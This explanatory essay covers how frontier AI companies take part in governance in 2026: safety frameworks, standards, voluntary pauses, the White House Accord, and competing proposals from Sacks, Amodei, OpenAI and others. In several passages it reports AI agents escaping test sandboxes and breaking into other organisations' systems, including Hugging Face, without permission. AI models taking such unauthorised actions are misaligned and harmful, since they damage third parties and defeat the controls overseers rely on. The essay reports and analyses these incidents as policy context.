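# How AI companies take part in governing AI: safety goals, technical standards and voluntary pauses

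## What it means for AI companies to take part in governance

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, company policies and informal pressures that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governments write some of these rules, and the companies that build the most capable systems write much of the rest. These companies decide which model abilities they would treat as dangerous, draft testing methods that others may adopt, sign pledges with governments, and occasionally delay a model. They also advise legislators on laws that will apply to the companies themselves.

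AI companies play a large part in governance because they hold resources that regulators need. Scott (2001) argued in *Analysing Regulatory Space* that the state never holds all regulatory power, because that power depends on information, wealth and organisational capacity as well as legal authority. He also argued that a regulated firm usually knows more about its own activity than the regulator does. His extreme example is New Zealand, which privatised its telephone company without creating a regulator. An official investigation later concluded that the company had in effect become the regulator of its own market.

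### From training to release

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The threshold changes with each new model, and policymakers disagree about where to set it. Third Way, a US think tank, considers the exact definition less pressing than having a policy that covers the most worrying capabilities.

Work on such a model starts with pre-training, a long and expensive run in which a neural network learns patterns from huge amounts of text and other data. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that scores well. The company then tests the model and uses it internally, often for months, before the public can use it, as AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes. In practice the stages overlap, because staff may use an early version while colleagues continue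 training it.

A company can hold back at any stage of a model's development. It can decline to start training, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did in November 2026 when it put off pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It can also stop partway. A few months earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had both halted some reinforcement learning after AI agents in test environments took unauthorised action on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Once a model is finished, a company can limit how its own staff use it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses any model that "advances the frontier" for research on still more capable ones. A company can also keep a finished model from the public, or release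 it with some abilities restricted.

Most public argument has been about release, but a promise that covers only release doesn't apply to the months before it, when a company may already be using the model internally. The model behind OpenAI's August 2026 pause had not been released to the public when it escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment in which the company was running it. Internal use also affects how fast AI advances. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed the faster progress since that summer mainly to AI's growing ability to help build its successors, which happens inside the companies. Amodei has an interest in the matter because his company sells these models and would have to obey any rule he recommends.

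### Goals, standards and pauses

A company sets a safety goal by deciding in advance what it will do if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. For example, a developer might decide that if a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, it will not release the model until safeguards such as filters and security reach a stated strength. Companies usually publish these goals in a safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, lists conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development as separate elements of these frameworks.

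Standard-setting turns a technique that one company uses into a written method that others can apply and outsiders can check. Testing for dangerous abilities is a good candidate. An evaluator who gives a model poor instructions or too few tools may wrongly conclude that it lacks an ability, and the policies METR compared include intentions to avoid this mistake. A standard would go further and specify how hard the evaluator must try, with what tools, and how to report the result, so that scores from different companies were comparable. Companies have begun to organise for this work. The signatories of the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, undertook to meet regularly to establish standards, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

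A pause is a stop to a release, a training run or other work, for a time or until some condition holds. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused frontier training efforts after the sandbox escape and moved resources towards safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Pacing is milder: a deliberate slowing of capability growth so that safety work can keep up. Amodei said explicitly that he did not mean halting training or technical progress. The two terms overlap in practice. Anthropic's November delay was a pause, because it stopped one run for a time, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presented the company's actions as steps towards pacing. The same essay called stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable".

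Safety goals, technical standards and voluntary pauses depend on one another. Without an agreed test, a company that sets a safety threshold decides for itself whether a model has crossed it. A company that pauses without a threshold has no obvious point at which to resume.

### Who writes, who checks, who punishes

"Self-regulation" is a loose term. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, applied it to everything from private arrangements that make no use of law to delegated rules that the state enforces, so two people arguing about whether it works may have different arrangements in mind. Scott defines regulation as any process that sets norms, monitors behaviour against them, and has some means of keeping people within them. It therefore helps to ask of any scheme who writes the rules, who checks compliance and who punishes breaches.

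Regulators sort schemes in much the same way. Ofcom's *Initial assessments of when to adopt self- or co-regulation* (2016), a statement of principles by Britain's communications regulator, distinguishes self-regulation, which industry administers without formal oversight, from co-regulation, which involves some statutory control, and from full statutory intervention. Several arrangements for frontier AI fall along that scale, from the most private to the most public:

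| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who punishes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own safety framework | The company | The company, and any evaluator it invites | Nobody formally; staff, customers and the press may react |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | The White House and the companies, by agreement | The companies and auditors from outside | Nobody formally |
| US pre-release review, June 2026 | The federal government | The federal government, if the company takes part | No penalty for staying out |
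| Licensed private regulators (a proposal) | Private bodies | The same bodies, under government oversight | The private bodies; the government reviews their licences |
| EU AI Act | EU legislators | Public authorities, using tests and reports that companies must supply | Public authorities, which can impose fines |

The rows do not form a strict ranking, because a scheme can combine government checks with voluntary participation. Under the June 2026 order, the federal government may vet an advanced model for up to a month before release, but developers choose whether to take part (Newsday, 2026). Three months after the order, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still urging the president to publish the framework, so outsiders could not readily judge its terms.

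Co-regulation falls between self-regulation and public regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies develop the standards, evaluations and audits, with few restrictions on how they do so, while a government authority licenses and periodically reviews them. Under public regulation, the EU AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to conduct safety testing and report incidents, as CGTN (2026) noted. Public rules could also cover training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes requirements to notify the government before a frontier training run and to inform it about security, and envisages allowing only developers who submit to oversight to train potentially risky systems.

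Purely private schemes tend to be weak at checking compliance and punishing violations. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways of governing AI models once they are in operation, defines industry self-regulation as a scheme in which the participants set the standards and rely on reputation, contracts and pressure on one another to enforce them. It rates self-regulation the weakest of four scenarios and the only one that would block any of the mechanisms it examines. Self-regulation would block three, all of which need a trusted third party to verify a claim. The paper acknowledges that this result follows partly from its definition, which excludes an industry that sets up accredited laboratories or independent auditors. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examines the promises frontier companies have made and finds that the companies revise them unilaterally and do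 not have to justify their safety decisions in any forum.

Ofcom judged that self-regulation is most likely to succeed when the industry as a whole has an interest in solving the problem, and unlikely to be appropriate when individual companies gain by staying out of the scheme or breaking its code. A race between AI developers looks much like the second case, because each may want the others to be careful while it moves ahead.

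### Complement or substitute

People often describe a company's voluntary measure as a complement to law, or as a substitute for it, without explaining how to tell. Testing the claim means comparing what legislators and companies do with what they would have done if the company had not taken the measure.

A voluntary measure complements public rules if, without it, those rules would have come later, been worse or never come. It is a substitute if a binding rule would have existed in its place. It may also make no difference to the law. The comparison has to include the quality of the rules as well as their speed, because a company can hasten a law that it has shaped to suit itself. Someone who only counted statutes would mistake this regulatory capture for a success.

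To tell whether pledges changed what companies did, we need to compare their conduct with what they would have done without the pledges. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, frontier laboratories have invested more in safety than any law required. Legal duty therefore cannot explain all of that spending, but the pledges may not explain it either, since companies also worry about lawsuits, customers and their own staff. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) grades the public conduct of companies that signed the 2023 commitments. These grades are necessary evidence, but a company may score well for things it would have done anyway.

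The two answers can lead to different judgments of a pledge. A pledge that displaces a law without changing anyone's behaviour harms the public, but one that displaces a clumsy law and makes companies much more careful might benefit it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) explores that possibility with a mathematical model of a short race to dominate a market using AI. In the model, punishing all risk-taking could produce bad outcomes, while letting developers choose whether to bind themselves and punishing those who broke their word produced socially beneficial ones. Peers or an institution had to impose the punishment, and most of the voluntary pledges in the table above have no one to do so.

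Whether a voluntary scheme looks like a replacement for regulation or an addition to it can depend on what it is compared with. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and PPC Land (2026) described his June 2026 order as a full circle that ended in a voluntary framework. The new scheme looks like a weaker replacement for a duty when compared with Biden's order, but like an addition when compared with the seventeen months between the revocation and the new order. Neither comparison is quite right, because the test is what the government would have done in June 2026 if companies had been unwilling to cooperate voluntarily. It might have imposed a duty or done nothing.

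Stated intentions help a little in telling whether a voluntary measure is meant to replace regulation, lead to it or head it off. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, when the White House presented the Accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, which makes substitution a policy. Amodei signed the same document but called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei's November essay offers Anthropic's voluntary steps as a first version of a law he wants. Voluntary measures can also raise the suspicion of forestalling, which means offering them first to head off a public rule. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggested that publicly putting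 safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

A company's motives for making a pledge don't settle whether the pledge leads to a law or delays one. Legislators may model a law on a pledge that was meant to prevent it, or feel less pressure to act after a pledge from a company that wants a law. Better evidence would be whether bills advanced or stalled after a pledge, whether legislators cited it as a reason to wait, whether a later statute copied company practice, and whether firms that signed nothing behaved differently.

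### Timeline, 2016 to December 2026

- 2016: AI companies begin pledging to follow ethical principles, some by joining bodies such as the Partnership on AI, according to *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025).
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, publishes an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.
- July 2023: Leading AI companies make voluntary commitments to the White House.
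- July 2023: OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic form an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.
- May 2024: Companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force.
- January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order on AI.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs the order creating a voluntary review of advanced models before release.
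- June 2026: Anthropic floats a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, to some scepticism in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.
- July 2026: In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI research.
- August 2026: OpenAI pauses frontier training efforts.
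- 1 September 2026: News breaks that Anthropic has paused some training, in Mills and Sabin (2026), *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.
- 12 September 2026: Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI endorse a slower pace.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic announces the delay to its next pre-training run.
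- December 2026: Anthropic's delay continues, with January as the earliest date for the run to begin.

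## The view that AI companies can police themselves

President Trump and his adviser David Sacks argue that the companies that build frontier models should be responsible for keeping them safe. They think government should mostly stay out until a model causes harm, and then let the courts and police deal with it. Both men have a stake in this. Basu observed that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Sacks, a venture capital investor, was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now helps lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He thinks the danger is overblown, and said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fear was "becoming a panic".

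### Why supporters trust the companies

Developers know more about their models than anyone else. After a White House meeting on 29 September 2026, Trump told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into the models because they are so complex, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The engineers who trained a model know how they tested it and where it failed, and an inspector would have to learn much of that from them. But this knowledge only helps if managers act on it. Duball also cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before one of its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Executives had reportedly called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks.

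Companies can also change what they do within days. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to pause training in August, and on 12 September the leaders of four rival laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, by Berkowitz's count. Congress is much slower. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the AI principles and proposals in an earlier House task force report, and supporters of self-policing fear the same would happen to a statute. But companies can also drop safeguards as quickly as they tighten them.

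Supporters expect the law, as well as goodwill, to keep AI companies in check. In a Bloomberg interview on 14 September, which 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026) summarised, Sacks called product safety a basic duty of any company. He agreed with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that AI companies are liable for their models and could face civil or even criminal cases if they release unsafe technology. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm that a defective product causes. A company that may have to pay has its own reason to find out which of its models are dangerous, so no regulator has to predict this. Reputation should have a similar effect, since customers can leave a company they no longer trust. Trump puts more weight on police work. If people misuse the models, he said, "we are going to nab them", and he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA.

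Liability may also burden small companies less than inspection does. Erick Erickson argued in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit and a startup cannot, whereas liability grows with what a product does. (Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's Claude had written almost the whole column.) The argument is reasonable, but it would also be an objection to the White House's own scheme if its outside audits became the norm for every developer.

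Another objection to a slowdown is competition with China. On 12 September, Sacks and other Silicon Valley figures argued that a slowdown would let less scrupulous rivals catch up, Berkowitz reported. In August, Sacks had accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. Amodei replied that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", according to Fortune (2026). The investor Chamath Palihapitiya warned the same month that excessive restrictions could drive capital out of the United States, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). The June order that Trump signed was lighter than earlier drafts, with 30 days of early access to models instead of 90, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive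 order after postponement last month* (2026).

Amodei accepts part of the argument about China. He wrote in September that the lead American companies hold over their authoritarian rivals limits how much democracies can slow down. A long approval queue could erase that lead, but a duty to report incidents would barely reduce it. Fear of China is therefore a reason to reject some rules, but a weak reason to reject law in general.

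Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, clearly shares the optimism behind self-policing, but it is less clear whether he opposes regulation by law. After the White House meeting, he said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety" and that developers were "moving together as one". Two weeks earlier, he had played down the risks of AI at an event where he took a call from Trump on stage. During the call, Trump dismissed the push for a slowdown as politically motivated. Nvidia sells the chips that developers train their models on, so a slowdown could hurt its sales. However, Huang did not say in these remarks that companies need no public rules, and the agreement he signed leaves room for them.

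### The White House Accord

That agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI, and the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for SpaceXAI and Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft, which develops its own models and holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

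The text is less than 400 words long. It rests on the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", a line that Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, quoted. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should then set up four layers of control, which Mascellino described:

1. The company runs internal controls during training and deployment. These monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, meaning how far it behaves as its developers intend. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and they should stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
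2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the people running the controls, receives reports from them and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

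The clause on hacking reflects the events of the summer. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. But as Deutscher noted, the leading laboratories already had controls like those in the first layer. The model behind the Hugging Face breach got past one of them. Any real change at these companies would have to come from better controls, or from the auditors and board committees in the other layers.

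The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They were noncommittal about legislation, writing only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law at some later point. They committed themselves to the four layers whether or not that happens.

Press accounts of the accord mention no deadline for any of this. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a company that ignores the accord, and no public authority is responsible for supervising it. According to Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026), Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and said it "really is a form of protection".

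The signatories were more restrained. Zuckerberg and Amodei each called it a start, and Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Eric Barbry, a French lawyer whom the news agency AFP interviewed for New Vision's article, asked who would punish a company that failed to comply. He also thought that companies could not simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing. If Barbry is right, much of the pressure on companies to follow the accord comes from the prospect of laws that Trump opposes.

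### Sacks's challenge to slow down

Amodei's essay of 12 September asked the US government to help rival companies discuss a slower pace without breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Late that night, Sacks replied on X that Anthropic and OpenAI should go ahead and slow down by themselves. They were the frontier, he wrote, so the "easiest way not to build superintelligence" was to agree not to build it. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told them to stop seeking an antitrust waiver and demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability. He also disputed the independence of METR, which Amodei had named as the kind of group to place inside AI companies.

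Sacks said that if the companies refused, their call for a slower pace would turn out to be a bid for "regulatory capture" or a "psyop" (manipulation campaign) timed for the election. Two days later he told Bloomberg that the companies seemed to be offering the government safety in exchange for exemptions from antitrust and liability law.

A refusal would not prove that a company uses safety as a pretext. The company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still decline to go first, because it would lose customers and influence to a rival that carried on. The challenge is also hard to reconcile with the warning about China. Sacks describes Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly, and if they slowed down voluntarily, the United States would lose as much ground as if a law had made them do it. His post makes more sense as a test of sincerity than as advice, and the companies have given him some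 evidence of sincerity. Both had paused some training before he posted, and in November Anthropic postponed a training run, though it continued to ask for legislation.

Sacks is less hostile to public rules than his post suggests. He told Bloomberg that the United States should have some transparency and auditing standards, as long as the auditors have no ties to any AI company. He is more worried about a collective body that starts out voluntary. According to Benzinga, he warned in August of a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", referring to the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. He expected its standards to become mandatory and to disadvantage open models, whose files anyone can download.

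So Sacks takes self-policing to mean that each company answers for its own products, but he sees an industry body that writes rules for everyone as a threat. The regular meetings on standards under the White House Accord could grow into such a body, yet Sacks welcomed the accord and said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

### Who pays when something goes wrong

A company has the best reason to police itself when it suffers the consequences of its own mistakes. AI companies suffer some of them, since an unreliable model drives away paying customers and a scandal can upset investors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", so safety problems can evidently interfere with a company's financial plans.

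When a model harms a stranger, the company pays only if the victim can identify the company and win in court. The Hugging Face breach has led to a test case, a California class action that, Duball reported, accuses OpenAI of violating the state's law on computer access and fraud. The plaintiffs also cite SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, to argue that the company can't excuse itself by saying that its model acted autonomously. Both arguments rely on statutes, so people who prefer this kind of liability to regulation still need legislators to write suitable law.

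Existing law leaves much unsettled. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws apply to harms from chatbots. That uncertainty may make a company that is worried about being sued more careful, but it also makes suing risky for victims. The EU has tried to reduce the uncertainty. From 9 December 2026, as Constantin noted, its rules will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims will not have to prove that the developer was careless. Constantin presented this as the approach Sacks was recommending, but the EU does not rely on liability alone, because it also has the AI Act.

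Companies can also lobby to reduce their liability. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability when someone used its models to cause serious harm, as long as it had not caused the harm "recklessly or intentionally" and had published safety reports, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. Sacks is consistent here, because he opposes trading safety promises for exemptions from liability. But anyone who relies on lawsuits to keep developers careful has to account for developers' efforts to change the law.

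Catastrophes are the hardest case for self-policing. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, Basu reported. A company can't pay more in damages than it has, so once a disaster is bad enough to bankrupt it, a worse one costs its owners nothing extra. The worst disasters would leave no one to bring a lawsuit. Responsibility for other harms is shared between companies. If one laboratory's haste leads its rivals to cut their tests short, people later injured by a rival's model will struggle to get compensation from the first laboratory.

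Alex Pascal, the executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, made a similar complaint to NPR about frontier developers "whose costs are borne by the American people". He wanted legal liability too, but alongside regulation and a change in the race between developers. Liability and reputation give companies good reasons to prevent ordinary product failures, but much weaker reasons to prevent the extreme harms that capability thresholds are meant to prevent.

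### Who decides what counts as oversight

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects to the accord on different grounds. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) argued that it lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He is concerned about whose interests guide the decisions, and had earlier written in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that laboratories need to decide with the public interest in mind.

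The four layers support his argument. The internal team and the external auditor both check whether the company's controls work, but the company decides what those controls are meant to do. A developer whose controls were designed to detect very little could pass both checks, as long as the controls worked as designed. Large companies organise their financial controls in much the same way, with internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the outside auditor judges the accounts against accounting rules that the company did not write.

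Supporters can reply that the signatories have promised to meet in order to write the missing standards, and that the people who build the models are best placed to draft them. Londono (2026) wrote *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He saw the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", though he thought other questions about governing frontier AI remained open. Sacks could add that a company with low standards still has to pay when its model does damage.

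The reply about liability works only for harms that a court can trace to a company and that the company can afford to pay for. The reply about standards depends on competitors agreeing to something stricter than each would choose for itself. The accord gave nobody the job of pushing them to agree. Someone outside the industry might do so, and Deutscher reported that Trump was considering a ten-person AI safety committee.

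## The view that company practice should lead to law

The companies that signed the White House Accord wrote that it might make sense, "over time", to turn its steps into law. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, thinks legislators should start now. He treats voluntary practice as a trial run in which companies try a safety measure, everyone sees how well it works, and legislators then require it of every developer, including those that would never have chosen it. In November 2026 he wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. His reason was that a single company could put the public at risk even if all the others operated safely.

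### Why practice came first

In June 2026, Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why Anthropic had not pushed for stricter law earlier. In 2023 and 2024, the company thought AI might one day help someone build a biological weapon or act dangerously by itself, but it did not know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then could have created a lot of pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Amodei cited the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

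Anthropic asked for transparency first. Developers would disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. Legislators could later use that evidence to write narrower, better rules. The company backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

By June, Amodei thought there was enough evidence, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much damage a frontier model could do to cybersecurity. He proposed rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that oversees aircraft safety. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

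This is a sensible way to regulate an unfamiliar technology, as long as the trial ends in time. Amodei worried that policymakers were already at least a year behind. People also disagree about when they have learned enough from a trial. In September, Amodei wrote that calls for a slowdown in 2023 "made little sense" because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had then, but the people who signed that year's open letter clearly disagreed. A voluntary trial also covers only measures that some company is willing to try, so legislators who wait for a working example will never get one for a rule that every developer dislikes.

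### How the race to the top works

Amodei uses the phrase "race to the top" to mean showing that a responsible practice is possible and letting competition push other companies to adopt it. Amodei says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Suppose a company publishes a safety framework. This takes some effort and exposes the company to criticism if it breaks its word. Some researchers who care about safety then choose that company over its rivals. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he says, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media exert similar pressure. The rivals then publish their own frameworks, and legislators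 have several working examples to draw on.

Safety frameworks spread before the law required them. In a June 2025 article opposing a ten-year ban on state AI laws, Amodei noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published such policies although no federal law required it, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. California enacted SB 53 three months later. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the legislative framework the company released with Amodei's June essay, notes that several states now require companies to describe their safety practices publicly.

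In this account, competition leads companies to adopt safety practices when they care about their reputation with recruits and customers, and law is meant to bind any company that doesn't care or that decides it can gain more by abandoning those practices.

### Three steps and five principles

Amodei's September essay set out a plan that starts with one company and ends with an international agreement. One of his reasons was the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

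In the first step, each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic immediately committed to this and asked governments to require it of others. Amodei borrowed the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff, and he considers it the key to verifying any promise about pace. In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not insist on this order.

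The third step addresses the objection that if the United States slowed down alone, Chinese models would catch up and pose the danger instead, as LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* points out. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while also holding it back through export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. These two aims may conflict, since China may be reluctant to make a deal with a country that is trying to slow it down. But a country that is falling behind may also have more reason to want a deal.

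In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for US legislation:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or starts using one internally. It also discloses serious incidents, and shares sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk, following a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary or secret decisions.
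3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** The law prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. One method would be a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors.
5. **Pacing.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

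In his June proposal, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model's deployment. His November principles would also let it block training and internal use, which would extend the law to the months before release. But the principles also moved ahead of the company practice that was supposed to come first. Anthropic had only just begun working with embedded evaluators when Amodei proposed making them compulsory. The trial for the fourth principle, Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait, was even newer. Amodei announced it in the same essay and described it as a small first step. No company had shown how an industry-wide limit on pace would work, so legislators would be the first to test the fifth principle.

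### A floor, with liability left intact

Amodei also wants to limit what companies get in return for accepting federal rules. The main dispute is about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Lotz reported that Amodei argues a federal AI law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should not preempt state law unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the company's proposal. Even then, Anthropic wanted states to keep control of matters outside the federal law's safety provisions, such as child protection.

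Amodei thinks a company that obeys an AI safety law should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. He thinks liability is not enough by itself and wants regulation as well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who is often critical of Anthropic, quoted these passages in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agreed with both. He called liability vital but thought it was not enough alone, because "the incentives do not line up".

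This answers part of David Sacks's complaint in September that AI companies were offering safety in exchange for legal exemptions. Amodei asks for no such exemption here, though he did want relief from antitrust law so that companies could discuss a slower pace. The liability he proposes is also milder than the EU's new product rules, because a victim would have to show that the developer was careless.

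### What the other companies want

On 30 November, the same day that Amodei published his principles, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that human control was both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit it. They proposed two principles. The first was that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. The second was that a company should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

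OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is about eight, and better predictors score lower. Perplexity is precise and easy to compute, but it is an incomplete guide to danger. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at a task, such as breaking into a computer, without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a limit based on perplexity alone could miss that change.

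Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the proposal did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman said only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the Canadian education writer Stephen Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the second principle, which could stop a company that had no adequate safeguards. But someone would have to enforce it, and the proposal does not give anyone the power to do so.

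OpenAI had said more about public rules in September, when its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for complementary national and international standards, along with common measurements and procedures for reporting incidents. It also listed building "an automated AI researcher" among the company's main goals, while looking for ways to keep people involved as AI improves itself. Amodei wants a law to slow this kind of work. His proposals mostly restrict how fast AI advances, while OpenAI's restrict how far it gets ahead of people.

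In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). It would be modelled on the organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Sacks attacked the idea of such a body the following month. Hassabis and Amodei are fairly close on this point, because Amodei would also accept testing by private organisations as long as the government authorised and inspected them.

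Meta has been the least willing to act collectively. Mark Zuckerberg said on 15 September that competition and liability gave companies enough reason to act individually on safety (CNA, *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*, 2026). This puts him closer to Sacks than to Amodei. But Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI laboratory, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Within hours, lawmakers were quoting him in support of a ban on superintelligence (Faisal, *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving*, 2026). So companies can influence legislation through their warnings as well as their practices, though not always in the direction they intend.

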